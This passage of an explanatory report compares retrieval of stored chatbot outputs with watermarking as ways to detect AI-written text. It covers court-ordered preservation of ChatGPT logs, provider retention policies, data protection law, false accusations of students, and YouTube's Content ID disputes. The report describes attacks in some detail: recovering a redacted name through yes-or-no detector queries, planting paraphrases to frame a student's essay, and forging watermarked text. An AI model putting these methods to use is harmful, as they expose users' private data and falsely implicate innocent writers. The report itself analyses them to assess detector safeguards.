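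- The burden was out of proportion. Compliance would take months of engineering work, and the logs contained household budgets, wedding vows, worries about illness and companies' trade secrets.

OpenAI had built its systems to erase a deleted chat within 30 days, so its engineers now had to intercept the data and store it separately.

Stein rejected the challenge on 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) quotes him calling it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. The publishers were right that a sample of saved chats cannot show what people chose to delete. But a random sample of the deleted chats could have shown whether they were different, and it would have been a much less drastic remedy than keeping everyone's.

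The two sides agreed to end the preservation duty. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) let OpenAI resume normal deletion from 26 September 2025, four and a half months after Wang's order. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set apart, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep preserving output from accounts at nearly 90 web domains that the publishers had named, many of them small news sites, wherever the users were.

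In October 2025, OpenAI said that the data it still held dated from April to September 2025 and that only a small, audited legal and security team could access it. A chat that an American user deleted in June 2025 was therefore still stored that autumn.

### Twenty million conversations

OpenAI faced demands to hand over its logs as well as preserve them. According to OpenAI, the Times initially asked for 1.4 billion conversations in May 2025. The dispute later narrowed to a sample of 20 million. OpenAI offered to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. This would in effect have been a retrieval search, with the articles as queries and ChatGPT's outputs as the database.

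Wang insisted that OpenAI hand over the whole sample of 20 million conversations. OpenAI's lawyers wrote in a memorandum of 24 November 2025 that the publishers themselves expected at most 0.006% of the conversations, about 1,200, to be potentially useful. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that Stein upheld Wang's orders in January 2026. OpenAI complied after a process meant to remove or mask personal information, and it controlled access so that the Times could not copy or print irrelevant chats. Such masking works best on names and addresses, and a long conversation about an unusual illness and a small employer may still identify its author after those are removed.

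On 9 March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million "recently discovered" conversations (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026, *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*). The order, quoted on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), covers one set of 78 million logs and another of 10 million, and provides for OpenAI to de-identify them. The publishers and a group of book authors wanted these logs because they dated from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Including the earlier sample, the court had now ordered OpenAI to hand over 108 million conversations.

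By July the news organisations were asking for sanctions. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports their allegation that OpenAI had deleted logs and concealed for two years that it had tools to search its training data and ChatGPT's outputs for their content. True or not, the allegation points to a risk for any company with a retrieval detector, which is that people who sue it will expect it to search its outputs for them.

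PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) summarises a brief of 23 October in which OpenAI says its expert found 24 verbatim reproductions in the 20 million conversations searched, or about one in every 830,000. The brief is OpenAI's own argument, but it also says the publishers' experts found similarly low rates. Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) reported on 2 November that the publishers, who assert rights in 10.8 million works, were still waiting for the judge to rule on whether they can win without a trial.

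A court could also order a provider to hand over its watermark key. That would seriously harm the provider, since anyone with the key could forge or remove the mark, but it would not expose any conversations.

### How long providers keep text

Providers already store many chats because many people want to reread them, and OpenAI held tens of billions before Wang's order. A retrieval detector would add little to the legal risk of storing these chats. The harder case is text that users and business customers have chosen not to keep.

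OpenAI normally erases deleted chats, temporary chats and API logs within 30 days. Anthropic also deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days, unless it needs them to enforce its usage policy or comply with the law, or the customer has agreed to other terms. Under these rules, a search on 1 November would find nothing that a developer generated through the API on 1 October. The company could still read a watermark in the same text years later if it kept the key.

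In 2026 Anthropic began keeping some text that it had previously agreed not to keep. Since 9 June, under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, it has stored the prompts and outputs of its most capable models, initially Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, for 30 days. Consumer plans were unaffected because Anthropic already kept those conversations. Organisations with zero data retention, including those that use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, had to accept retention to use the new models, though they could confine it to a separate workspace or account.

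Anthropic's reason for storing conversations was to detect misuse, which is sometimes visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one will work. Each attempt may look harmless by itself, and a company that discards each one immediately cannot notice the series. Anthropic says that by default none of its staff can read the stored conversations. Approved reviewers can open them in cases such as an automatic safety flag, and a log that they cannot alter records each access.

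The policy was hard to accept for banks, hospitals and law firms, whose own rules often restrict who may hold their data. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (19 August 2026) described Private Safety Processing, a rival approach that OpenAI was testing with early customers. It is meant to find patterns of misuse across related interactions and send OpenAI only a narrow safety signal.

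Two weeks later Anthropic offered a compromise. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which the monitoring data can stay in the customer's own cloud account, under the customer's encryption keys. Automated programs scan the data and send any warnings to the customer's staff. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable models with no retention. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* attributes the change to pushback from businesses. Its title overstates the change, because Anthropic calls the exemption temporary and its *Covered Models* still gave a 30-day minimum as the default in late November.

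Monitoring for misuse and checking who wrote a text both require stored outputs. If large customers would not accept 30 days of storage to help stop cyberattacks, they are unlikely to accept longer storage so that strangers can check essays. If their outputs stay in their own cloud accounts, Anthropic would also have no central database to search.

### What a yes or no gives away

A retrieval detector can leak information even if nobody steals the database. Anyone who queries the detector can learn whether the database contains similar text, and therefore whether somebody generated such text with the model. Computer scientists call this membership inference. Krishna and colleagues raised the problem themselves, because outputs often repeat private details from users' prompts.

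Suppose an employee drafts a letter with a chatbot, and the company publishes it with one name blacked out. The stored output has 100 words, and the detector reports a match when more than 60% of the words agree. To recover the name, an outsider submits the published letter and replaces its words with nonsense one at a time until the detector stops reporting a match, which means exactly 60 words agree. The outsider then swaps one of the nonsense words for a possible name. A wrong name leaves the score at 60%, but the right one raises it to 61%, and the detector reports a match again. Trying 50 names would take 50 queries. This attack works less well against a detector that compares embeddings, since one name hardly changes them.

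Krishna and colleagues proposed several safeguards, and each has a drawback:

- **Vetted users.** The provider could admit only people such as college teachers, under an agreement not to misuse the service. This reduces the number of potential attackers, but it also shuts out a student who wants to contest an accusation.
- **Rate limits.** Capping the queries from each internet address would slow the attack on the letter. Someone with a few dozen addresses, or a few days to spare, could still finish it.
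- **Yes-or-no answers.** Hiding the score and the matching text prevents a user from simply reading other people's outputs, but the attack on the letter needs only a yes or a no. It also leaves an accused writer unable to see what the match was.
- **Removing private details.** The provider could delete names and similar details before storing an output. Names are among the words that most help BM25 find a paraphrase, so detection would suffer.

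They also suggested differential privacy, which means adding enough randomness that one person's record barely affects the answers. In its standard form, for any two databases $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record,

$$\Pr[\text{yes} \mid D] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{yes} \mid D']$$

where a smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger privacy. Let $D$ contain a certain output and $D'$ be the same database without it. If the detector says yes 1% of the time when the output is missing, then with $\varepsilon = 1$ it can say yes at most 2.7% of the time when the output is there. To catch 97% of outputs at that false positive rate, $\varepsilon$ would have to be at least 4.6, which is weak protection. The conflict is unavoidable, because a detector is useful only if a single stored output can change its answer. Randomness could still help to hide details of the prompt behind an output.

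Watermark detectors can also leak information, mainly the kind that helps people remove or forge the watermark. But they do not rely on a record of past conversations, so an outsider cannot use a detector to find out what other people have asked.

### Ways of keeping less

A provider could reduce the danger by storing less than the full text. Storing only a cryptographic hash of each output would be the most private option, but a search would then find only exact copies. Hashing every run of eight consecutive words would help detect partial copying. An answer of 500 tokens has about 375 words and 368 such runs. If someone replaced a random quarter of the words, about 37 runs would survive, which is enough for a match. If they replaced half, only one or two would be left, and a stock phrase could produce that many by chance. DIPPER's full rewrite of the passage about HMS New Zealand shares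 at most five consecutive words with the source, so a search for eight-word runs would find nothing. At eight bytes each, the hashes would also take up slightly more space than the text.

Storing hashes instead of text still reveals some information. A thief can check whether anyone generated a particular short sentence by hashing it and looking for a match. Mixing a secret key into the hashes would stop a thief who doesn't have the key, but the provider's staff could still test guesses, and a court with power over the provider could have them tested. Embeddings are more vulnerable because a guess only has to be close, but they have the advantage of letting a search find paraphrases.

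Keeping outputs for a shorter time limits how much a thief or a court can obtain and produces fewer false positives, but retrieval can't detect text whose record has been deleted. A week might be enough for a social network checking new posts, while a teacher marking a term's coursework would need several months, and a journalist checking an old document could need years.

Cryptographers have designed private search protocols that let someone query a database without revealing the query to its owner. With a suitable protocol, a teacher could check a student's essay without showing it to OpenAI, and would learn nothing about the database beyond the answer. The provider would still hold all the outputs, so this protects the person asking more than the people whose text is stored. It also takes a lot of computation, because in the basic designs the provider's computers must process every entry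 for each query. Skipping some would reveal which entries the query did not concern. For ChatGPT, each search would have to process 190 terabytes of text for every month covered. Searching for close matches is harder than looking up exact ones.

A watermark that points to a record would make the search unnecessary. Souverain (2025), in *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe*, distinguishes zero-bit watermarks, which show only whether a model wrote the text, from multi-bit ones, which can also carry information such as the date. Zero-bit watermarks are the most common and need less computation. Giving each of a month's 75 billion outputs its own number would take a 37-bit watermark. If a detector needed 50 tokens to read each bit reliably, the text would have to be about 1,400 words long.

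The provider could then look up the numbered record and compare it with the text, without checking anyone else's output. If the user had deleted the record, the watermark would still show that the model chose the words. But a paraphrase that destroyed the watermark would also destroy the pointer to the record, so the design gives up retrieval's main strength, its resistance to paraphrasing. The design would also let the provider trace a text to an account, which Anthropic chose not to do with Claude.

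The watermark could instead encode only the date, which takes fewer bits. Twelve bits are enough to number every day for 11 years, and the provider would then have to search one day's outputs instead of a month's. This doesn't shrink the search if rewriting has removed the date.

### Data protection law in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies when stored outputs contain information about identifiable people, as many chats do. Its data minimisation rule limits companies to the personal data they need for a stated purpose, and another rule limits how long they may keep it. People can also ask a company to erase data about them. A provider that already stores chats to monitor abuse may not be allowed to reuse them to check authorship, since that is a different purpose.

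Google DeepMind's researchers objected to retrieval on similar grounds when they introduced SynthID-Text in *Nature* in 2024. They argued that it takes scale and coordination, and that it raises privacy concerns because a provider must access and store all interactions with its model. They were proposing a competing method, and their description is a little too broad, because the basic detector needs only the outputs. Even so, watermarks weaken the legal case for storing everything, because a company that can recognise its text with a key will have trouble showing that it needs an archive of everyone's chats for the same purpose. The company could reply that a watermark often fails after heavy paraphrase. A regulator would then have to decide whether catching paraphrased text justifies the archive, and none appears to have ruled on this.

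The right to erasure creates a further problem, since a student could generate an essay, ask for its deletion and then hand it in. Krishna and colleagues argued that detection is a good enough reason to override such requests for a time, and pointed to three exceptions in the GDPR:

- Freedom of expression and information is the weakest fit. The exception is easier to apply to someone who publishes information than to a company that keeps private chats in order to check them.
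- The exception for legal claims might cover a text already in dispute. It is hard to stretch to billions of texts that will probably never be the subject of a claim.
- The exception for legal obligations depends on EU or national law. The AI Act requires providers to make generated text detectable, but it does not tell them to keep a copy.

An American court order does not count as a legal obligation for this purpose either. OpenAI therefore faced a possible conflict between Wang's order and European users' right to erasure while the order was in force. This probably explains why the agreement of October 2025 freed OpenAI from having to keep those users' data.

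A provider could try to avoid the problem by storing outputs without linking them to accounts. The text might still contain the user's name, however, and the provider would no longer know which entries to erase when that person asked. The detector could find the entries if the person supplied a copy of the text, but the provider could not easily tell whether the request came from the person who generated the text or from someone else who wanted to remove the evidence.

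## False matches and the people they harm

A search of stored outputs can find a match for text that a person wrote. The match may be a coincidence, because the person and the model independently produced similar text, or the model may have output text that the person had already written. A stricter threshold makes coincidental matches rarer, but it does not protect writers whose own essays are in the database, because even a perfect search engine would find those matches.

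### Coincidences in a growing database

Krishna and colleagues used a threshold that gave a 1% false positive rate on 15 million outputs. If the comparisons are independent, that threshold allows about 7 false matches in 10 billion comparisons. At 2.5 billion prompts a day, ChatGPT would add a trillion outputs to a database in about 13 months. With the same threshold, a human text would then have about 670 chance matches on average.

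To get back to 1%, the provider would need a threshold that produced one false match in 100 trillion comparisons, about 67,000 times fewer than before. The stricter threshold would also miss more paraphrases. If the trends in the 2023 test continued to a trillion outputs, which is far from certain, retrieval would catch about 41% of paraphrases of the Wikipedia-style text and about 93% of paraphrases of the Project Gutenberg text.

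Suppose that schools check a million essays that students wrote without AI. The table shows how many essays each detector would flag, again assuming the comparisons are independent.

| Detector and threshold | Essays wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| Retrieval, threshold set for 1% on 15 million outputs | 10,000 |
| Same threshold, 2 billion outputs | about 740,000 |
| Same threshold, a trillion outputs | practically all |
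| Green-list watermark, *z* above 4 | about 30 |
| Any watermark set for a 1% false positive rate | 10,000 |

The watermark's error rate does not grow as the model generates more text. The last row matters because OpenAI's published target is 1%, so a watermark is safer than retrieval only if the provider chooses a strict threshold. But a strict threshold requires only slightly more evidence. According to the European Commission's study on marking text, a provider with a lot of traffic may want to flag fewer than one human text in a million. In the green-list test, this raises the threshold from a *z* of 4 to about 4.75, so a 200-token passage needs 80 green tokens instead of 75.

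For a search of a trillion stored outputs to wrongly flag only one in a million human texts, the chance of a false match in each comparison would have to be one in a quintillion. The provider would also have trouble confirming that it had reached this rate, because without a formula for the error rate it would need to test several million texts known to be human just to observe a few errors. Krishna's team used 3,000 human texts in its main comparison.

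False positives add up when people use several detectors of either kind at once. A school that sent each essay to ten providers, each with a 1% false positive rate, could wrongly flag nearly 10% of the essays its students wrote themselves.

### Common subjects and long copies

Treating the comparisons as independent gives only a rough estimate, because an essay about *Hamlet* is far more likely to match another essay about *Hamlet* than to match a recipe. In Krishna's experiments, adding 6,000 answers to the same questions lowered the embedding search's detection rate on GPT2-XL's answers by about 12 points. Adding 43,000 chatbot responses on varied subjects, which users had shared on ShareGPT, lowered it by only 2.9 points.

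An average error rate can hide large differences between writers. A 1% rate could mean no errors on 90% of essays and a 10% error rate on the remaining essays, which answer the most common questions. Students would be at particular risk because a whole class answers the same question in the same week, and some of them will ask a chatbot. Limiting the search to that week, as Krishna and colleagues proposed, would exclude billions of unrelated outputs but keep the chatbot's answers to classmates. The risk is also high for any text that can be written in only a few ways, such as the translation of a single sentence. Krishna and colleagues concede that it may be impossible to tell human and machine versions of such a text apart.

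Long verbatim matches rarely have this problem. With two equally good choices at every token, as in the earlier example, the chance that a person's stretch of 100 tokens matches one anywhere in a trillion outputs of 500 tokens is about 3 in 10 quadrillion. Even if this estimate were too low by a factor of a billion, a coincidental match would be very unlikely. One text must be a copy of the other, or both must come from the same source, but the match alone does not show which.

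### Human writing in the database

Proofreading is probably the most common way for a person's own work to end up among a model's outputs. If a chatbot corrects 20 words of a student's 1,000-word essay, the provider's log holds the whole corrected version. Even the student's original draft has an F1 score of 0.98 against that version, well above any threshold low enough to catch a paraphrase.

Of the corrected essay's roughly 1,330 tokens, perhaps 30 reflect a real choice by the model and so can carry a watermark. If half of those are green instead of the usual quarter, the essay has seven or eight more green tokens than expected, while the standard deviation for a text of this length is about 16. The *z* score is about 0.5, so the detector would normally not flag the essay. If the model had rewritten a third of the essay, the same calculation would give a *z* score of 7, and the detector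 would flag an essay that was two-thirds the student's own words.

Search Engine Journal's *Claude's Watermark Confirms AI Output, Not Authorship* reports that as soon as Anthropic announced its plans, people who use Claude to edit their own writing objected to having it marked. Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency* describes their fear that readers will take a watermark as proof that AI did all the work. A style-based detector has already put one academic in this position. Stanciuc (2026), in *A Berkeley professor wrote about students cutting corners*, reported that the detector had judged a mathematics professor's newspaper article on falling standards to be partly AI-assisted. The professor said she had used AI only to edit it, which is consistent with the detector's result.

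Whether such a result is an error depends on what the person checking wanted to know. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) describes two ways to classify human writing that a model has lightly edited. A detector that flags it is correct if the writing counts as AI text, but the flag is a false positive if the writing counts as a person's work with some assistance. The Commission's study makes a related point about the AI Act's exception for AI that only assists a writer. Its author knows of no technique that directly measures the difference between improving an essay's style and writing the essay from scratch.

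Both methods give misleading results when a model translates someone's writing. If Claude translates a student's Polish essay into English, the watermark and the log both link the text to Claude, although the argument and the research are the student's. Anthropic warns on its help page that "Claude may not be the original author" of marked text, and lists proofreading, translating, summarising and converting files as examples. Whether a student may hand in a machine translation depends on the school's rules, which a detector cannot take into account.

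Quoted text causes false matches mainly in retrieval. Chatbots repeat poems, laws and news stories on request, and the log stores these too. Even at the low rate that OpenAI's expert reported in the copyright case, ChatGPT's log would gain about 600 verbatim copies of the publishers' work a day, assuming five prompts per conversation. A search of the log could then attribute a reporter's own article to ChatGPT.

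A short quotation inside a longer essay is less risky if the search compares whole texts. Suppose a 1,000-word essay and a stored 400-word answer both quote the same 100 words of a speech. If nothing else matches, the F1 score is 200/1,400, or 0.14. But searching passage by passage, the obvious remedy for retrieval's poor results on mixed documents, would give the quotation a perfect score. A provider would then have to exclude quotations or show the person checking the text which passage matched.

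Models can also recite passages that they memorised in training. Krishna and colleagues give the example of the Gettysburg Address, which a search would find among a model's outputs once the model had recited it. They suggest that the provider also search the model's training data and treat text found in both places as memorised. This would prevent a false match for the speech, but not for an article from last week that a user pasted into a chat. It might also exempt some text that chatbots wrote, because training data from the web probably includes such text. A watermark test would rarely produce a false match for a memorised passage, because the key has almost no influence on its wording.

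### Planted and forged evidence

Because a similarity score is the same in both directions, a search that can trace a rewritten chatbot answer to the stored original can also trace a human article to a stored rewriting of it. People often ask chatbots to shorten or simplify something they are reading, and each request may add a paraphrase of someone's work to the log. A plagiarist who uses a chatbot to disguise a stolen article also adds one, and a later search might cast suspicion on the original writer.

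Someone could also cause a false match on purpose. Sadasivan and colleagues describe a teacher who asks a language model to paraphrase a student's essay. The provider stores the paraphrase, and the detector then labels the student's original as AI-generated. In their experiment, planted text fooled the retrieval detector every time, even though the attacker had no access to the database.

Only the provider can read the database, but every user adds to it with each prompt, so an attacker doesn't need to imitate anything. The Commission's study nevertheless ranks logs with signed metadata as the hardest marks for outsiders to imitate, on the grounds that only the provider can reach the stored data.

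A stored paraphrase that is newer than the submitted essay cannot be its source, so checking the dates could protect the student and expose a teacher who planted it. The dates would not help if a classmate obtained the draft and planted a paraphrase before the deadline.

A watermark is harder than retrieval to use against a particular person's finished work. The watermark is in the choice of words, so a forger has to write new text or alter the old, and can't add the evidence to an essay that a student has already handed in. Sadasivan and colleagues forged text watermarked with the green-list scheme. They collected a million responses from a small watermarked model, inferred part of the green lists for 181 common words, and built a tool that helped people write in the favoured words. The detector's AUROC fell from 99.8% to 1.3%, which means it nearly always scored the forgeries higher than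 the model's real output.

The forgeries were poorly written. In the published example, 42.6% of the tokens are green and the *z* score is 4.36, above the usual threshold of 4. The text begins "the first thing you do will be the best thing you do" and continues in much the same way. Such a passage could embarrass a provider, but it would be odd to accuse a student of submitting it. The attack was also easier because the scheme used only one token of context. The Commission's study describes a more general threat, in which someone trains an open-weight model on a large amount of a provider's watermarked text and the model learns to produce the watermark too.

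The study also found that marks which survive editing are easier to misuse, because a third party can change what a text says without removing the mark. Suppose Claude writes a 200-word leaflet telling patients to take two tablets a day, and someone changes "two" to "twelve". With a watermark that looks back four tokens, the change affects about five of roughly 270 positions, so the leaflet would still test as Claude's. A search of the log would also match it, with an F1 score of 0.995. But the provider could use the stored copy to show that Claude had written "two", which it could not do with the watermark.

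Signed metadata is hard to forge because a forger would need the provider's private key, but anyone can remove it by copying the text. The study concludes that combining signatures with watermarks does not fully solve the problem, because an attacker can strip the signature and then alter the watermarked words.

### Students accused by style detectors

No provider offers the public a search of its stored text, and few outsiders can test for a watermark. The documented cases of harm therefore involve style classifiers, mostly in schools and universities. These cases are still evidence of how institutions treat a detector's result.

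The clearest ruling so far concerns Orion Newby, a student at Adelphi University in New York. His professor ran an essay through Turnitin's detector, which gave it an AI score of 100%, according to Steptoe's *AI and Plagiarism in Higher Education*. The university found that Newby had plagiarized, ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop and rejected his appeal. CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* reports that he wrote the essay himself, with help from school tutors, and that a second alleged offence could have led to expulsion. His parents hired a lawyer, and he won the lawsuit.

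On 28 January 2026, Judge Randy Sue Marber of the state Supreme Court in Nassau County, a trial court, called Adelphi University's decisions "without valid basis and devoid of reason". Newsday reported that she ordered Adelphi to expunge Newby's record. According to LCW's *Court rules that university must expunge record for student*, the court found that Adelphi had not meaningfully addressed contrary AI-detection evidence Newby submitted and had not followed its own code of conduct. The ruling is mostly about fairness and does not settle how accurate Turnitin is.

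Other disputes are more recent or unresolved. Wallace (2026), in *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments*, reported in October that a senior at the University of Houston-Downtown won an appeal after receiving an F for allegedly handing in AI-generated assignments. Crowell's *Ivy League Lawsuit Centers on Alleged Impermissible Use of AI in Academia* describes a suit in which a student, under the name Doe, alleges that the detector is unreliable and biased. GradPilot's *AI Cheating Lawsuits Tracker* (2026) lists a suit that Takashi Kato brought against the Palo Alto school district in May, after Turnitin rated his son's essay on *The Crucible* 76% AI. Kato alleges that the software flagged boys in the class far more often than girls, and that staff ran his son's handwritten rewrite through it without the family's consent.

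eWeek's *Parents' Legal Battle Over AI Cheating Backfires* reports that a Massachusetts judge sided with a school that had lowered a student's grade for using AI. The family said it would continue the case.

Errors may fall much more heavily on some groups than on others. Goldbach (2026), in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper*, cites a test in which seven detectors wrongly flagged 61% of 91 essays by non-native English speakers. The figure is an old one, and newer detectors may do better. But Sadasivan and colleagues proved a limit that applies to any detector working from style alone:

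$$\Pr[\text{model text flagged}] \le \Pr[\text{human text flagged}] + TV$$

*TV* is again the distance between model and human writing, and the human writing can be that of one person or one group. If the distance between a model's prose and a group's prose is 0.3, a detector that catches 90% of the model's texts must also flag at least 60% of the group's. The distance must be at least 0.89 for a detector to catch 90% of the model's texts while flagging only 1% of the group's.

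In October 2026, Chopra reported in *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors* that American universities were turning away from AI detectors, although chatbots had made large-scale cheating easier than ever. A watermark would give universities a better-understood error rate, but they would still have to decide how much AI help to allow. *Watermark in the Classroom* (2025) approaches this with conformal prediction, which sets a threshold from comparable examples. A teacher could rank a new essay's watermark score among the scores of past essays that followed the rules. If the new essay outscores all 199 past essays, the chance of this happening to a student who also followed the rules is 1 in 200. With only 30 past essays, the smallest chance the method can give is 1 in 31. The paper therefore treats small classes separately, along with small groups of students whose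 work differs from the rest.

### What an accused writer could examine

Goldbach, who founded a plagiarism-detection business, says that when the older software caught a student copying a paragraph, the university could show the source and its date at a hearing, whereas a style classifier gives a score without an explanation. The accused student can respond with drafts, notes, witnesses such as Newby's tutors, or a lower score from another detector.

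Retrieval could restore something like the older kind of evidence, because the provider could show the matching output, when the model wrote it and the prompt that produced it. The prompt would often settle who wrote the text. If a student had pasted in an essay and asked for corrections, the prompt would contain the essay as it was before the model edited it. This isn't conclusive, since the student could have generated the essay with another company's model, but it's much more informative than a detection score.

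Answering only yes or no would protect other users' privacy, but it would also stop an accused writer from telling a planted paraphrase from a genuine match. If the matching output came from the writer's own account, the provider could show it to the writer without exposing anyone else. If it came from a stranger's account, a neutral reviewer could read the record and report its date and the extent of the overlap. According to the Commission's study, a log look-up could also return a user ID. This would quickly show whether the account belonged to the accused, but it would also let institutions find out who had asked a chatbot for what.

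A provider that reported a match would also need to keep the matching record, including the prompt, until the case was over. OpenAI and Anthropic normally delete many records within 30 days, but Newby's parents won four months after CBS News first covered the dispute.

A provider has less evidence to show with a watermark than with retrieval. It could disclose the score, the number of tokens it counted and how often human text scores as high. An expert could check the arithmetic, but only someone with the key could check that the words match the key. A court might let an independent expert use the key in confidence. The accused writer could also cite Anthropic's caveat that the mark may come from heavy editing, and produce earlier drafts to show who wrote the text.

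A university may be able to join Anthropic's private preview of the detector, but the student it accuses cannot. Anthropic says on its help page that a detected mark is "not fully conclusive", but the page doesn't describe a way to contest one. YouTube, by comparison, lets people dispute Content ID matches.

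## YouTube's Content ID

YouTube's Content ID finds copyrighted music, films and television programmes in the videos people upload. It has run since 2007 and now makes billions of claims a year, so it has a far longer record than any search of stored AI text. *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement* (Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues, 2026) traces its origin to legal pressure. The media company Viacom sued YouTube for $1 billion in 2007, and record labels threatened similar suits. YouTube wanted to satisfy copyright owners and still let anyone upload a video.

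### From a reference file to a claim

Copyright owners supply the database themselves. In its Copyright Transparency Report, YouTube describes a process with four main steps:

1. An owner gives YouTube a reference file, such as a song or a film, with its title and details of who holds which rights in which countries.
2. YouTube computes a fingerprint of the file, which works much like a perceptual hash.
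3. When someone uploads a video, the software compares it with the fingerprints.
4. If part of the video matches, Content ID makes a claim and carries out the owner's standing instruction. The owner can block the video, leave it up and collect its advertising revenue, or leave it up and only track its audience.

Copyright owners choose to collect the advertising revenue for over 90% of claims. They can choose differently for each country, so a video may earn money for a record label in one country and be unavailable in another.

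For music, Content ID first looks for the same recording. If it finds none, it compares melodies, so it can recognise a new performance of a known piece. The melody search is closer to an embedding search, since both are meant to recognise a work after someone has redone it.

Owners also set the threshold for automatic claims, based on how much of the upload or the reference matches and whether the match is in the sound, the picture or both. A record label could, for example, automatically claim every video that contains more than 30 seconds of a song and have its staff review shorter matches. So the company that sets the threshold usually earns money from each match.

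### Who can add references

YouTube's *How Content ID works* limits direct access to owners of exclusive rights to a substantial body of original material that people frequently upload to YouTube. In 2025, 7,626 rights holders had access and 4,454 used it, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*, a news summary of the latest transparency report. Those 4,454 accounted for 99.48% of all copyright actions on YouTube, and software made most of their claims automatically.

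Rights holders without direct access to Content ID have weaker tools. Anyone can ask YouTube to remove a particular video through a public web form, which 295,531 rights holders used in 2025. Another 173,338 used the Copyright Match Tool, which finds likely copies and lets the owner decide what to do. Small owners can also use Content ID through a music distributor or another company that has access, usually for a fee or a share of the revenue.

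YouTube restricts access to Content ID because one invalid reference file can produce claims on thousands of videos, while a false request through the web form affects only one or a handful. Between July and December 2023, YouTube's reviewers rejected requests covering over 6% of the videos reported through the web form as likely false claims of ownership, more than ten times the rate for the removal tools with limited access. Content ID would probably attract similar abuse if it were open to everyone.

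This caution puts small owners at a disadvantage. Arnórsson and colleagues uploaded commercial recordings and found that Content ID claimed about 94% of those from the three major label groups but only about 57% of those from independent labels. Exclusion may not explain the whole gap, since some independent labels may have chosen not to take part.

### How an uploader can object

An uploader who thinks a claim is wrong has up to three chances to object.

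| Step | Time limit for the claimant | What the claimant can do |
|---|---|---|
| Dispute | 30 days | Release the claim, let it lapse, reinstate it or request removal of the video |
| Appeal | 7 days | Release the claim, let it lapse or request removal of the video |
| Counter notification | 10 business days | Start a court action, or YouTube restores the video |

The claimant decides both the dispute and the appeal. According to YouTube's *Dispute a Content ID claim*, this is because the company does not know who has licensed what and cannot judge exceptions such as fair use, the American rule that permits some unlicensed copying.

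If an uploader appeals a claim, the claimant can keep it only by filing a formal legal request to remove the video. If the request is valid, YouTube takes the video down and gives the channel a copyright strike, which counts against it under the site's rules on repeat infringement. The claimant can delay the removal for seven days, during which the uploader can avoid the strike by withdrawing the appeal and leaving the claim in place. In the second half of 2023, 84% of failed appeals ended with the uploader withdrawing the appeal or deleting the video.

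In September 2022, YouTube cut the time claimants have to answer an appeal from 30 days to 7, reducing the combined maximum for a dispute and an appeal from 60 days to 37. An uploader whose video is blocked may be able to skip the dispute and go straight to an appeal, though this too can end in a strike, according to YouTube's *Appeal a Content ID claim*. While the parties disagree about a video's advertising revenue, YouTube holds the money and later pays it to the winner. Delay can still harm uploaders of Shorts (vertical videos) longer than a minute, because these are blocked while any claim is active, even if the claimant only wants the revenue, according to YouTube's *Learn about copyright claims*.

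At the last step, YouTube checks each counter notification before forwarding it to the claimant. It forwarded 21% of those it received about removals in the second half of 2023. Some of the rest gave poor reasons, such as having credited the owner, but the check can also stop a good case. *How an AI Content Mill Put a Real Musician Through Copyright Hell* (Gault, 2026) describes the case of Samantha Shokin, who had recorded a Bulgarian folk song that is in the public domain. In October 2026 she found that YouTube had removed her video and given her a strike because a company called Media Nov Records claimed the copyright, using a removal request rather than a Content ID claim. YouTube refused both her counter notifications and told her to contact the company, which ignored her.

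Media Nov dropped its claim within minutes of an email from Gault's publication, 404 Media, according to Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026). Media Nov said in explanation that the video had received no views, though it had 125,000.

YouTube is extending its matching tools to find resemblances as well as copies. On 4 December 2026, Diab (2026), in *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*, announced a tool that looks for AI imitations of a participating artist's singing voice and lets the artist request removal. People can already file likeness claims over AI versions of their face or voice, and these claims have their own grounds for dispute. *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos* (Rijo, 2026) lists four categories, including one for videos in which the person does not appear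 at all. YouTube has also said it will show creators both the claimant and the person whose likeness the system detected, but it has not disclosed how many disputes of this kind succeed.

### Eight million overturned claims

Content ID made 2,502,941,368 claims in 2025, 14% more than in 2024. That is about 1.25 billion per half-year, up from over 700 million in the first half of 2021. Uploaders disputed 12,840,608 of the 2025 claims, or 0.51%, and won 67.42% of the disputes, overturning about 8.66 million claims, or nearly 24,000 a day. This total excludes appeals, of which uploaders won 75%. By December 2024, YouTube had paid rights holders over $12 billion in advertising revenue through Content ID.

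For the second half of 2023, YouTube published the number of cases at each stage:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Claims | 1,016,137,305 |
| Disputes | 4,180,335 |
| Disputes that the uploader won | 2,775,188 |
| Appeals, including those that skipped the dispute | 179,008 |
| Appeals that the uploader won | 97,175 |
| Removals after a failed appeal | 13,486 |
| Counter notifications after those removals | 2,996 |

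Together, the disputes and appeals overturned 2,872,363 claims, or about one in 350.

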